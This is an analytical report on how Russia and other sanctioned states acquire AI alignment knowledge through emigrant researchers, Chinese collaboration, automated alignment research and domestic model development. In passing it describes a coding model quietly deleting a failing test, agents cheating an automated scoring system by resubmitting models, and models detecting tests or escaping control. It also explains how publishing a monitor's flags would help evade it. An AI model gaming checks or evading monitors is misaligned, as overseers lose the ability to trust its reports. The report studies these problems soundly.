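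Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI researchers who have left Russia. The nearest figure comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The great Russian brain drain* (2023), which compared archived staff lists from leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg and identified at least 270 academics who had left the country, including 160 from HSE and 32 from Skoltech. That count includes academics in other fields and leaves out employees of Yandex, Sber and other companies, where much of Russia's AI research takes place. Together with Lovakov's ranking of fields, it suggests that Russia has probably lost a substantial number of AI researchers, but there isn't enough data for a useful estimate of how many.

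### Five careers

The effects of losing a supervisor can last a long time. Wachs cites research on Germany showing that places that lost academics to Nazi persecution and wartime bombing produced less research for decades, while those that lost only buildings recovered sooner. Interpretability is a small field in Russia, so one departure could end a line of work. Emigration has not ended the field, however, since the AIRI and T-Tech groups did their best-known work after 2022.

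Elena Voita was an early specialist in interpreting language models at Yandex. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), she and her colleagues found that a few of a translation model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, had recognisable functions, such as following grammatical relations. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in one part of an English–Russian model barely affected its translations. By 2023 she was publishing from Meta's AI research laboratory. The war may have had little to do with this, because she had already done a doctorate at Edinburgh.

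Voita's course on language processing is free online in English and covers interpretability. She began teaching it at Yandex's School of Data Analysis in 2018 and moved to the school's Israeli branch in 2022. Students in Moscow can still read the lessons but can't easily ask her for help with an experiment.

Dmitry Vetrov, who built a large machine-learning group at HSE, now works at Constructor University in Bremen but still writes papers with people in Moscow. His co-authors on *The Devil Is in the Details* (2024), about editing photographs with neural networks, were at HSE and AIRI. He evidently still shares some of his knowledge with them, though in this case that knowledge is about capability methods.

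Pavel Izmailov studied at Moscow State University and wrote papers with Vetrov in 2018. In 2023 he was among the OpenAI researchers who tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, a central alignment problem missing from the Moscow groups' papers. He had left Russia years before the invasion, so emigration was already taking away people who might have started this work in Moscow.

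Mikhail Burtsev, an AI researcher who signed a letter against the war, left Russia in September 2022, according to Laurent's Bloomberg column *Ukraine War* (2024). He took one of ten three-year posts that the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences had created for scientists from Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. He told Laurent that emigration had hardly affected the war so far but that its effect would be "big" over time. Burtsev kept his Russian co-authors after he left. With researchers at AIRI and MIPT, he wrote *BABILong* (2024), which tests whether language models can reason about facts scattered through very long texts.

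Of these cases, Maxim Panov's is the closest to safety research. He taught at Skoltech before moving to Abu Dhabi. He co-wrote *LM-Polygraph* (2023) with researchers at Skoltech, AIRI and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The software estimates the uncertainty of a language model's answers, which can help users notice fabrications. Companies want that too, so his case is only modest evidence that emigrants pass on safety research for its own sake.

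Prominent researchers like these find it easiest to keep working with former colleagues, so the connection is probably weaker for a typical emigrant. Ding found that in most host countries, emigrants from Russia became less likely to be first or last author and more likely to be listed in the middle, which usually means joining somebody else's project. A researcher in that position has few places to offer former students and little say in who joins the team. Wachs adds that emigrants transfer knowledge successfully only if they remain part of both communities, and doubts that people driven out by war will do so. Joint papers from 2023 and 2024 don't show that the connection will last, because the work may have begun before the co-authors separated.

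### The risks of staying in touch

Russian law has made these connections harder to maintain. The June 2025 law provides for a list of scientific and technical activities in which foreign citizens and organisations may take part only with the FSB's prior consent. If work on language models falls under the list, a Moscow group may need permission for a joint project with Meta or a German university, even if its contact there is a Russian citizen.

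Orlova writes that under the law on "undesirable" organisations, working for one can bring up to five years in prison. A Russian at Stanford or Berkeley therefore has a strong reason not to go home to give a lecture or teach a summer school. A colleague in Moscow has to consider whether a joint paper would count as taking part in the university's activities.

Treason cases make people cautious even when no specific law forbids contact. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them charged with treason. Starost (2026) reports in *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* that collaboration with foreign colleagues was among the grounds for prosecution in one Novosibirsk case. The accused scientists pointed out that the science ministry had required them to publish abroad and work with foreigners.

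Russia's friendly relations with China do not protect scientists accused of passing it secrets. Investigators made this accusation against the physicist Dmitry Kolker, who died of cancer on the second day of his detention. Starost describes him as convicted, though he can hardly have stood trial in that time.

Starost's interviewees disagree about how far the danger extends. A mathematics professor, whom the article calls Andrei, says he knows of nobody imprisoned for treason simply for dealing with foreigners unless they had access to classified information. He thinks most cases in military or dual-use research arise from disputes over money and contracts. Dmitry Dubrovsky, a sociologist and historian, replies that outsiders can't check what is secret, because only an expert with FSB clearance may decide, and the prosecution chooses the expert. He adds that officials had usually approved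 the contacts with foreigners in advance.

The scientists Starost names include several physicists, a mathematician and an oceanographer, but nobody known for AI research. By Andrei's account, someone who studies published models at a civilian institute runs little risk by emailing someone in London. The risk is probably greater at an institute that also works for the military. Dubrovsky's objection explains why even a cautious person can't be certain of staying within the law.

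Contact with foreign colleagues has nevertheless continued. In The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation*, a climatologist says foreign collaborators still write and offer support, although the authorities have begun collecting data on academics in touch with foreigners. Researchers in the article also describe paying for things abroad with Kazakh bank cards and downloading Western data while outside Russia. They work in earth science, but an AI researcher could use the same methods.

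### Why some went back

Western countries have not made it easy for scientists to leave Russia for good. Orlova describes long security checks, visa restrictions and an academic job market much more competitive than in the 1990s. Scientists told Novaya Gazeta Europe that foreign universities often disapprove of past work at Russian institutions, including ones that aren't under sanctions. The newspaper found several dozen researchers who had deleted their post-2021 work in Russia from their ORCID profiles.

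Orlova says, without giving a figure, that a significant number of scientists returned, partly because some mathematicians, physicists and chemists could get much better working conditions in Russia than in the West. Mironenko reports in *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* that the OutRush project surveyed 8,500 Russian emigrants of all kinds and found that 8% of those who had left after the war began went home between 2023 and 2024. Of those who returned, 34% said they couldn't find a good job abroad, 34% missed Russia and 32% disliked the country they had moved to. *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* (2026), a Russian study of IT specialists who emigrated, found that the most serious loss was ties to family and friends.

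A researcher who returns after two years in a foreign laboratory can bring back knowledge that papers leave out. However, people who return because they couldn't find a good job are less likely to have worked in a leading laboratory. AI specialists also have better prospects abroad than most scientists because companies compete to hire them, and Orlova doesn't include AI among the fields where Russia offers better conditions. The AI researchers who could teach the most are therefore probably among the least likely to return.

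### How much of the gap China fills

Orlova writes that by 2026 joint publications with Chinese colleagues had reached 22% in Scopus, more than with any other country. She doesn't say what the 22% is a share of. Most Russian papers have no foreign author, so it is very unlikely to be a share of all Russian papers and is probably a share of those with at least one foreign co-author. If a quarter of Russian papers had a foreign co-author, for example, about 5.5% of all Russian papers would have a Chinese one. The statistical handbook she cites came out in 2025, so the figure must describe a year before 2026.

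Ding gives a lower figure. Among scientists who stayed in Russia, partners in East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.46% of international collaborations in 2013 to 12.62% in 2023. Ding counts each partner country separately, so a paper with co-authors in China, Germany and Italy counts as three collaborations. This makes China's share of collaborations smaller than its share of papers. The two figures cover different years, but they would agree if the average international paper involved about 1.7 partner countries, which is plausible.

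Western and Northern Europe's share fell from 40.65% to 29.99% over the same decade but was still more than twice that of East and South-East Asia. By 2023, then, collaboration with China had replaced only part of what Russia had lost, and Russian scientists were still working with Europeans.

Fewer people have moved to China than papers suggest. Lovakov found no significant increase in Russian researchers moving there after 2022, and China isn't among the 20 most common destinations for the developers in Wachs's study. Ding lists China among the main destinations for Russian scholars, which is consistent with Lovakov's finding if a steady number had been moving there since before the invasion.

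About 66,000 Chinese citizens study in Russia and about 22,000 Russians study in China, according to Orlova, and the governments plan to increase both numbers fivefold. Chinese institutions also offer well-paid contracts to Russian researchers and lecturers. Much of the unwritten knowledge the two countries exchange may therefore be going from Russia to China.

In return, Russian scientists get equipment and the use of experimental facilities. Russia and China have more than 160 joint degree programmes and at least 27 joint educational institutions. MIPT has signed over 35 agreements with Chinese partners since 2022, in fields including AI, and has opened joint laboratories. Skoltech works on AI and quantum technology with Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, and some of its scientists won joint Russian–Chinese grants in December 2025, including for AI. Orlova's outlet,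 T-invariant, reported in April 2026 that one of Vladimir Putin's daughters had finished setting up a closed AI infrastructure on Chinese chips at Moscow State University.

Orlova doesn't mention alignment or interpretability in any of her examples. She covers science as a whole and describes most projects in a phrase, so she could easily have left out a safety project. But the projects she describes are mostly industrial or strategic. Other evidence is thin but similar. HSE University reports that when the Russian–Chinese Association of Applied Research Institutes met, more than 100 participants from Chinese universities and representatives of 15 Russian ones discussed using AI in education and industry.

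This is unsurprising, because China publishes about a third as much on AI safety as the United States does, relative to its total AI output, according to the Georgetown figures. A randomly chosen Chinese co-author would therefore be about a third as likely as an American one to work on safety, though a Russian who wanted to learn alignment from Chinese researchers could seek them out. Peking University has a well-known alignment group, but its joint institute with Russia has centres for mathematics, chemistry, physics, earth sciences and life sciences, and none for computing. Tsinghua's work with Skoltech is a more promising route, if any of it concerns how models behave as well as what they can do.

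Russian developers can get capability methods from China just by downloading its open-weight models. Safety research depends more on personal contact, and for that the United Arab Emirates may be at least as useful to Russia as China is. Russian emigrants in Abu Dhabi already write papers with researchers in Moscow, and MIPT is negotiating joint degrees in AI and machine learning with MBZUAI, one of the universities that produced *LM-Polygraph*.

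## Safety knowledge that is not published

A paper contains only what its authors were willing to disclose and able to write down. The people who build the strongest models know considerably more about making them safe than they publish, and few of them have former colleagues in Moscow, let alone Pyongyang, who could learn it from them directly.

### What laboratories keep to themselves

Companies keep much of the detail of their safety training private. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% on an automated audit of its behaviour, which they attribute to extensive alignment training. Anthropic doesn't publish the full method for that training, so readers can see how well it worked but can't repeat it.

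Companies also keep records of AI incidents. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of these incidents rely on news articles, and data on incidents outside the public record may be crucial for estimating risks. Suppose an employee notices that a coding model has quietly deleted a failing test so that its work appears to pass. The company may change the model's training, and developers elsewhere may never hear about it.

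Some safety knowledge loses its value once it is public. A company may have one model monitor everything another model does and report anything suspicious. If the company published exactly what the monitor flags, people who wanted to misuse the other model could avoid doing those things. If test questions are published, later models may train on them, and a high score then shows little more than familiarity with the test. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep some evaluation sets private.

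Experience with the strongest models is the hardest knowledge to get from outside. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in frontier models, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Such failures could become dangerous in a more capable successor. A researcher in Tehran can't study them if they don't appear in any model available there.

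Companies also keep capability knowledge secret, including their data mixtures, failed experiments and methods for keeping thousands of processors running together. They do this mainly to stay ahead of competitors, and they have less commercial reason to hide safety work. Anthropic, for instance, published the settings that the AIRI group used to train its SAE. But a secret test, unlike a training recipe, may work less well once a rival has read it.

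### What a released model gives away

Capability knowledge is generally easier to recover from a released model than safety knowledge. The files of an open-weight model show its architecture, including the number and size of its layers. A developer who trains a smaller model on its answers can also check whether the training worked. If the original solves 80% of a set of programming problems and the copy solves 75%, most of the skill has carried over.

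Some safety training carries over in the same way, and the smaller model may learn to refuse dangerous requests as well.

A model's weights don't include its developer's incident records, monitoring software or private tests. No one can tell from a well-behaved model which faults the developer found and removed before releasing it. Someone who fine-tunes the model on Persian text may bring one of those faults back without knowing to look for it.

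A copied model is also harder to check for safety than for skill. Counting its lies across a thousand test questions doesn't show a developer whether it would lie when it had more to gain and saw no sign that anyone was checking. The original developer may not know either, but it probably has better tests and a longer record of past failures.

The difference is smaller for faults that are easy to measure. A developer with a good public test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, can try methods until one works, without knowing how Anthropic reduced sycophancy in Claude.

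### What the atomic bomb shows about tacit knowledge

Some knowledge would stay in the laboratory even if a company published all its files. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, so people can transfer it "by impersonal means" such as documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge can't be transferred that way. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design, and that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented".

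*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about the study, uses the Soviet bomb as one of its main examples. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They included some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, but the designers also had to develop engineering skills that they couldn't get from Fuchs's description. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

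Computers had not removed the need for experience in designing nuclear weapons by the 1990s. American designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. The laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified material. They produced a design, which suggests that much of the knowledge needed to design a bomb was public even then. But they never had to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British projects had met many of their practical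 problems in building theirs. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

The comparison with AI works best for the largest models, because few people have trained one, a failed run is expensive, and much of the skill is judging when to stop an experiment or distrust a result. Safety work depends on similar judgement. For example, an experienced evaluator may suspect that a model passed a test only because it detected that it was being tested.

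The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker for small models. A state that wants a bomb has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone with an internet connection can download model weights. Mistakes also take little time to make and learn from. Training an SAE takes a little over a day on one A100 processor, so a student in Moscow could train a dozen bad ones in a fortnight and learn something from each.

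Trial and error is probably a better substitute for experienced colleagues in capability research than in alignment. Researchers can tell whether a bomb exploded, and usually whether a capability method raised a score, but an alignment method can fail without anyone noticing. American weapons designers faced a related difficulty after nuclear testing stopped, and Gusterson (2005) describes them using simulations to train a new generation to maintain weapons they couldn't test. Alignment researchers also can't safely test the case that worries them most, a very capable system with a real chance to escape human control.

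### Research by closed models

If AI systems can do alignment research, a country may need fewer experienced researchers but will need access to capable systems. Chen and colleagues, two of whom did the work at Anthropic, reported in August 2026 on an attempt to automate part of this research. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open-weight model.

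Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, inspected the code and rejected any method that used test questions or answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor, received a score and started again.

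The score measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained model scored $s$, with 1 as the maximum, the method closed the fraction

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for instance, gives $c = 0.5$. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these fractions, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closed 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

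For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained model in nearly all open-ended audits with Petri, Anthropic's testing tool.

A problem described as "mitigated" may be only partly fixed. In two sycophancy runs with the system's main parts in place, the agents closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

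The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had very little to beat on three of the seven failures, because no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

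Running one agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 hours on one H200. A university in Moscow could probably find that much computing power. The target models are all free to download, and the Chen group has published its code. But the university can't officially get Opus 4.8, which served as both the researcher and the monitor that checked for cheating.

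If much of alignment research moves in this direction, states without the best closed models will lose research capacity even when every paper is public. A researcher in Moscow may earn far less than the $150 an hour the American study paid its researchers, but can't try 150 methods in two days.

Automated research could also make some knowledge easier to transfer. Each agent had to write down its data, objective and settings before training, and another monitor rejected papers that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Human researchers rarely document their attempts so thoroughly. If a company published these records, a reader in an isolated country would learn about hundreds of methods, including the ones that failed. In a test on sycophancy, removing the agents' internet access made no detectable difference, but removing the survey of earlier research lowered the share of the gap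 closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that a laboratory with a good offline library could use a similar system.

The method depends on having a reliable test, and the central problems of alignment mostly lack one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, concerns research tasks where people struggle to tell good work from bad. The main risk it describes is that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then release a misaligned system, believing it was safe. A country with few experienced alignment researchers would be especially exposed, because fewer people there could question the results.

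### Whether open models are close enough

Open-weight models follow closed ones within months. Chen and colleagues give Opus 4.8 a score of 158 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scores 6.4 points lower, which is less than the average gap between open and closed models. An open model as capable as Opus 4.8 should therefore follow it fairly soon.

Isolated developers may not need a model that strong. In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 (156 on the same index) worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. If a slightly weaker model can help align a stronger one, a Russian developer could plausibly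 use a downloaded model to help align its own model, especially if its own is no stronger than the downloaded one.

This reply has some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues used Claude models as their researchers, so their main results don't show how well an open model would do the same work. General test scores may not predict well how a model performs in two days of independent research. An open model might also cheat more, or catch less cheating when used as a monitor. Claude cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

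Hardware is another constraint. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, which exceeds the combined memory of six Nvidia H100s. Sber or Yandex could run one, but most university groups couldn't. By the time an open model matches Opus 4.8, the leading companies will also have moved on to stronger models, and may have found failures in them that the older models never showed.

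The delay should therefore do little harm to a developer who wants to fix familiar faults in a model well behind the frontier. It is a bigger problem for researchers who want to contribute to the field's hardest problems, because they would be using older tools to study models that others had finished studying.

### Areas where rivals could work together

Whether governments and companies should share this knowledge depends on what exactly they would be sharing. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical AI safety by asking whether cooperation would

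- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide,
- help a rival catch up,
- expose other sensitive information, or
- give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They write about geopolitical rivals in general, with the United States and China as a case study of current cooperation, and assess the risks without trying to measure the benefits. Their conclusions are roughly as follows:

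| Area | Example | Main concerns | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security; a partner could plant a backdoor | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States could shape the standards to their own advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A partner could use it for dangerous work or tamper with it | Worse |
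| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests could reveal secrets or ways to make models perform better | Worse |

Verification reveals relatively little because it can be limited to confirming claims that both sides already know about. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols also reveal little because they mostly consist of existing knowledge.

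Evaluations are riskier to publish because a thorough tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. But testing for false or biased answers reveals much less than testing for hacking skills, and general software such as Inspect, the British testing framework, probably exposes nothing sensitive.

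Alignment and interpretability aren't among the four areas, though the same questions apply to them. Sharing methods for training sparse autoencoders on public models would expose few secrets, and the three states can already get these methods. Helping a developer apply them to its own largest model would be riskier, because the helpers would probably also give advice on training and running that model.

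### When states shared nuclear safety technology

The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links. Bucknall and colleagues take this precedent from *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He is not the Ding who counted emigrant scholars.

Ding's explanation is based largely on the complexity of the technology. When a safety device is simple, a state can describe the idea and let its rival build the device. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, so specialists from both sides have to work together for some time. They may reveal weapons secrets in the process, which makes this kind of help much harder without trust.

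The United States and Russia exchanged nuclear security techniques from 1994 to 2005, when their weapons scientists had unusually close contact. A similar exchange between the United States and China began in 1994 but ended in 1999, amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

A description of a newly discovered AI failure resembles the early permissive action links. A company can explain that its model began to hide mistakes after certain training, and other developers can look for the same problem. Sharing a complete monitoring system is more like transferring a complex device, since the recipient would need help adapting it and the sender would reveal how its own defences work. Russia, Iran and North Korea have almost none of the contact with American laboratories that such a transfer would need. The knowledge easiest to share with them is therefore the kind a company could simply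 publish.

Sharing would also be pointless if the recipients had no interest in safety, but China's record suggests that authoritarian states can care about it. Schmidt Sciences, which supports Ding's research through a fellowship, quotes him on China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. But Chinese airlines fly many Boeing and Airbus aircraft, so they had close contact with foreign manufacturers and a strong commercial reason to learn from them, while an AI developer in Tehran has neither.

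### The case against sharing

One objection is that recipients could use safety methods to make their models more capable. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful as well as better behaved, and the AIRI group used interpretability to raise a model's score in a mathematics competition. An American official could reasonably refuse to help a Russian military supplier for this reason alone.

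The other objection is about political control, because a method that makes a model do what its developer intends works whether the developer wants honesty or propaganda. Chen and colleagues' system needs only a set of tests and a model to train. They chose tests for failures such as deception, but a government could add one that counts criticisms of its leader. The agents would then look for the training method that reduced those criticisms with the least damage to the model's mathematical ability. Anthropic's rules might prevent Claude from doing this, but they wouldn't bind someone running an open model with the published code.

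These objections are strongest against direct technical help and the release of complete systems. They are much weaker against publishing descriptions of failures and incidents, which help other developers recognise a danger without giving them much new control over their models. Withholding established alignment methods would also achieve little, because they are already public and a censor can block forbidden topics with cruder tools. It is probably sensible to publish warnings and ordinary safety tests widely, but withhold tests for weapons-related skills and the details of monitoring systems. Publishing to everyone also avoids most of the legal difficulty of serving an institution on the SDN list.

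### Official channels

The main international bodies offer the three states little access to unpublished safety knowledge:

| Channel | Russia | Iran | North Korea | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | No | No | No | Joint testing of models |
| Expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | No | No | No | A review of existing research |
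| UN scientific panel on AI | Citizens eligible | Citizens eligible | Citizens eligible | A review of existing research |
| BRICS | Member | Member | No | Statements and discussion of AI governance |

The network is the most useful of these for passing on practical experience. Bucknall and colleagues report that its members have run a joint testing exercise using Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. People who test a model together can learn things from each other that they would never put in a paper. The network started in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, and China was not among them either.

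The *International AI Safety Report* is public, so a state left off its panel loses influence more than information. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues came out on 3 February, and anyone in Moscow or Tehran with an open internet connection can read it. The UN panel has a similar purpose but a wider political base. The General Assembly, where all three states have a vote, appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

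BRICS is the only one of the four that has Russia, Iran and China as members, and Chinese laboratories have relevant experience to offer. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role and stressed national sovereignty and fair access to technology. BRICS has no joint model-testing programme comparable to the network's, so a Russian developer who wants to learn from a Chinese laboratory's mistakes would do better to approach the laboratory directly.

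## Safety work in Russian AI models

Russian developers have learned much from Chinese laboratories, but nearly all the lessons they report are about capability. Sber, Yandex and T-Bank publish enough about their models to show this. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, 2025) describes Sber's first open GigaChat models, and Sber has since released model cards for much larger ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) explains how Yandex made a new open model, and *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) does the same for T-Bank's.

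### Chinese designs and Chinese weights

| Model | Foreign starting weights | Main designs and teachers from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B (Sber) | None | DeepSeek's arrangement of experts |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (Sber) | None | DeepSeek V3's architecture |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | None reported | DeepSeek's attention, combined with GatedDeltaNet |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen's architecture |
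| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (Yandex) | None | Moonshot's attention methods, DeepSeek's routing |
| T-pro 2.0 (T-Bank) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 as teachers |

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. GigaChat-A3B has 20 billion parameters but uses about 3.3 billion for each token. As in DeepSeek's design, some experts (two here) are always active, and the model picks the rest from a larger pool. In *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, Sber describes its next generation as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on its own data. Sber also adopted DeepSeek's form of attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier text, and its method of predicting several tokens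 at once.

New methods reach Russian developers quickly. According to its model card, Sber's July 2026 flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, rescales its internal activity in a way that closely resembles a method Qiu and colleagues had published that January. Yandex tried Qiu's method, but the version that worked slowed training by about 5%, so the team looked for something that would slow training less. In March 2026 Moonshot published Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones, and Yandex released a model using it before the end of the year.

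In The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, a policy paper, Russian companies appear more dependent than this. The paper claims that they can fine-tune existing models but can't train them from scratch, and that models from Yandex and Sber are reportedly Chinese ones with extra training. This is right about Alice AI LLM, which Yandex made in 2025 by training Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens. But both companies say they have since trained large models from random starting weights. They have a commercial reason to say so, because Russian state bodies must favour domestic software. Yandex's claim is nevertheless easy to believe, since its report is detailed and the computing power is within reach. Its new model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and learned from 17.5 trillion tokens in the main stage, which takes roughly

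$$6 \cdot (3\times10^9) \cdot (17.5\times10^{12}) \approx 3.2\times10^{23}$$

operations. A thousand H100 processors running at 40% of their top speed would need about nine days. Sparse models rarely run that efficiently, and the trial runs cost a good deal more, but a company that can obtain a modest cluster can evidently do it.

Yandex also added its own work to the published parts it used. To see what each change contributed, the team trained four versions of the model on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used the architecture of Qwen3-Next, another Chinese model, and averaged 63.0% on a set of tests. Better data raised the average to 67.0%, then the new architecture raised it to 68.6% and new training settings to 69.1%. Data preparation, much of it Yandex's own work, produced almost two-thirds of the gain, though the split might have differed if the team had made the changes in another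 order.

At full size, the model failed in a way that the smaller ones had not. Some of the experts' outputs grew rapidly until the training loss jumped. The team reproduced the failure in a model with fewer layers, tried several published remedies, and finally adapted a penalty that other researchers had used on a different part of such models:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\log \sum_j e^{x_{ij}}\right)^2$$

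Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th output for token $i$, and $B$ is the number of tokens. The largest outputs dominate the inner sum, so the penalty limits them and has little effect on the others. Yandex's engineers have now gained some tacit knowledge of large training runs without working at an American laboratory.

T-Bank depends on Chinese weights most directly. Its first T-pro model used Qwen 2.5, and its second, T-pro 2.0, uses Qwen3. According to The Russia Program, the bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. For T-pro 2.0, the Gen-T Team replaced 34,000 little-used tokens in Qwen's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. This cut the average word from 3.63 tokens to 2.71 across eight languages written in Cyrillic. The team then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions, with answers written by a larger Qwen model. T-pro 2.0 scored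 72.6 on difficult requests from Russian users, against 59.6 for the original Qwen3-32B, but only 54.1% against 52.9% on Russian olympiad mathematics, so most of its reasoning ability evidently came from Qwen3.

### The safety methods in the reports

Sber and T-Bank have both adopted an alignment method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. T-Bank had its model generate 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions, scored them with a second model trained to predict preferences, and paired the best answer with the worst.

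Standard DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the two answers. The model can do this by making both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. Mamedov and colleagues thought this contributed to fabricated answers and unstable training, so they changed the loss to

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta_w \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta_l \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right) - \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}$$

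where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse answers, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The standard version has a single $\beta$ and no final term. (The sign of that term here follows the paper's verbal description.) Separate weights let Sber put more emphasis on making the good answer likelier, and the final term pushes in the same direction.

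Sber then tested its models on ruHHH, a Russian adaptation of Anthropic's questions about honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. On the harmlessness questions, GigaChat-A3B scored 55.2% before instruction tuning, 75.9% after it, and 79.3% after DPO. These scores fit a test of 58 questions, so DPO added two correct answers on harmlessness, as well as about three on helpfulness and none on honesty. The larger GigaChat 2 Max scored 94.8% on harmlessness, matching the human score and getting one more question right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But ruHHH measures whether a model can recognise good behaviour, and a model that recognises the harmless answer may not give it.

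The table below compares what the companies report. "Not found" means the main text of their reports and the GigaChat 3.5 card don't mention the work, though the company may have done it privately. "Not done" means the company's own account rules it out.

| Method | Sber | Yandex | T-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and preference training | Fine-tuning, DPO and, in GigaChat 3.5, online reinforcement learning | Not done on the released base model; fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on internal versions | Fine-tuning and DPO; online reinforcement learning not done |
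| Refusal training | Not described separately; trainers rate answers for safety, among other things | Not found | Not described separately; "toxicity and safety filtering" |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Outside safety testing | Not found, apart from a Russian leaderboard | Not found | Not found |
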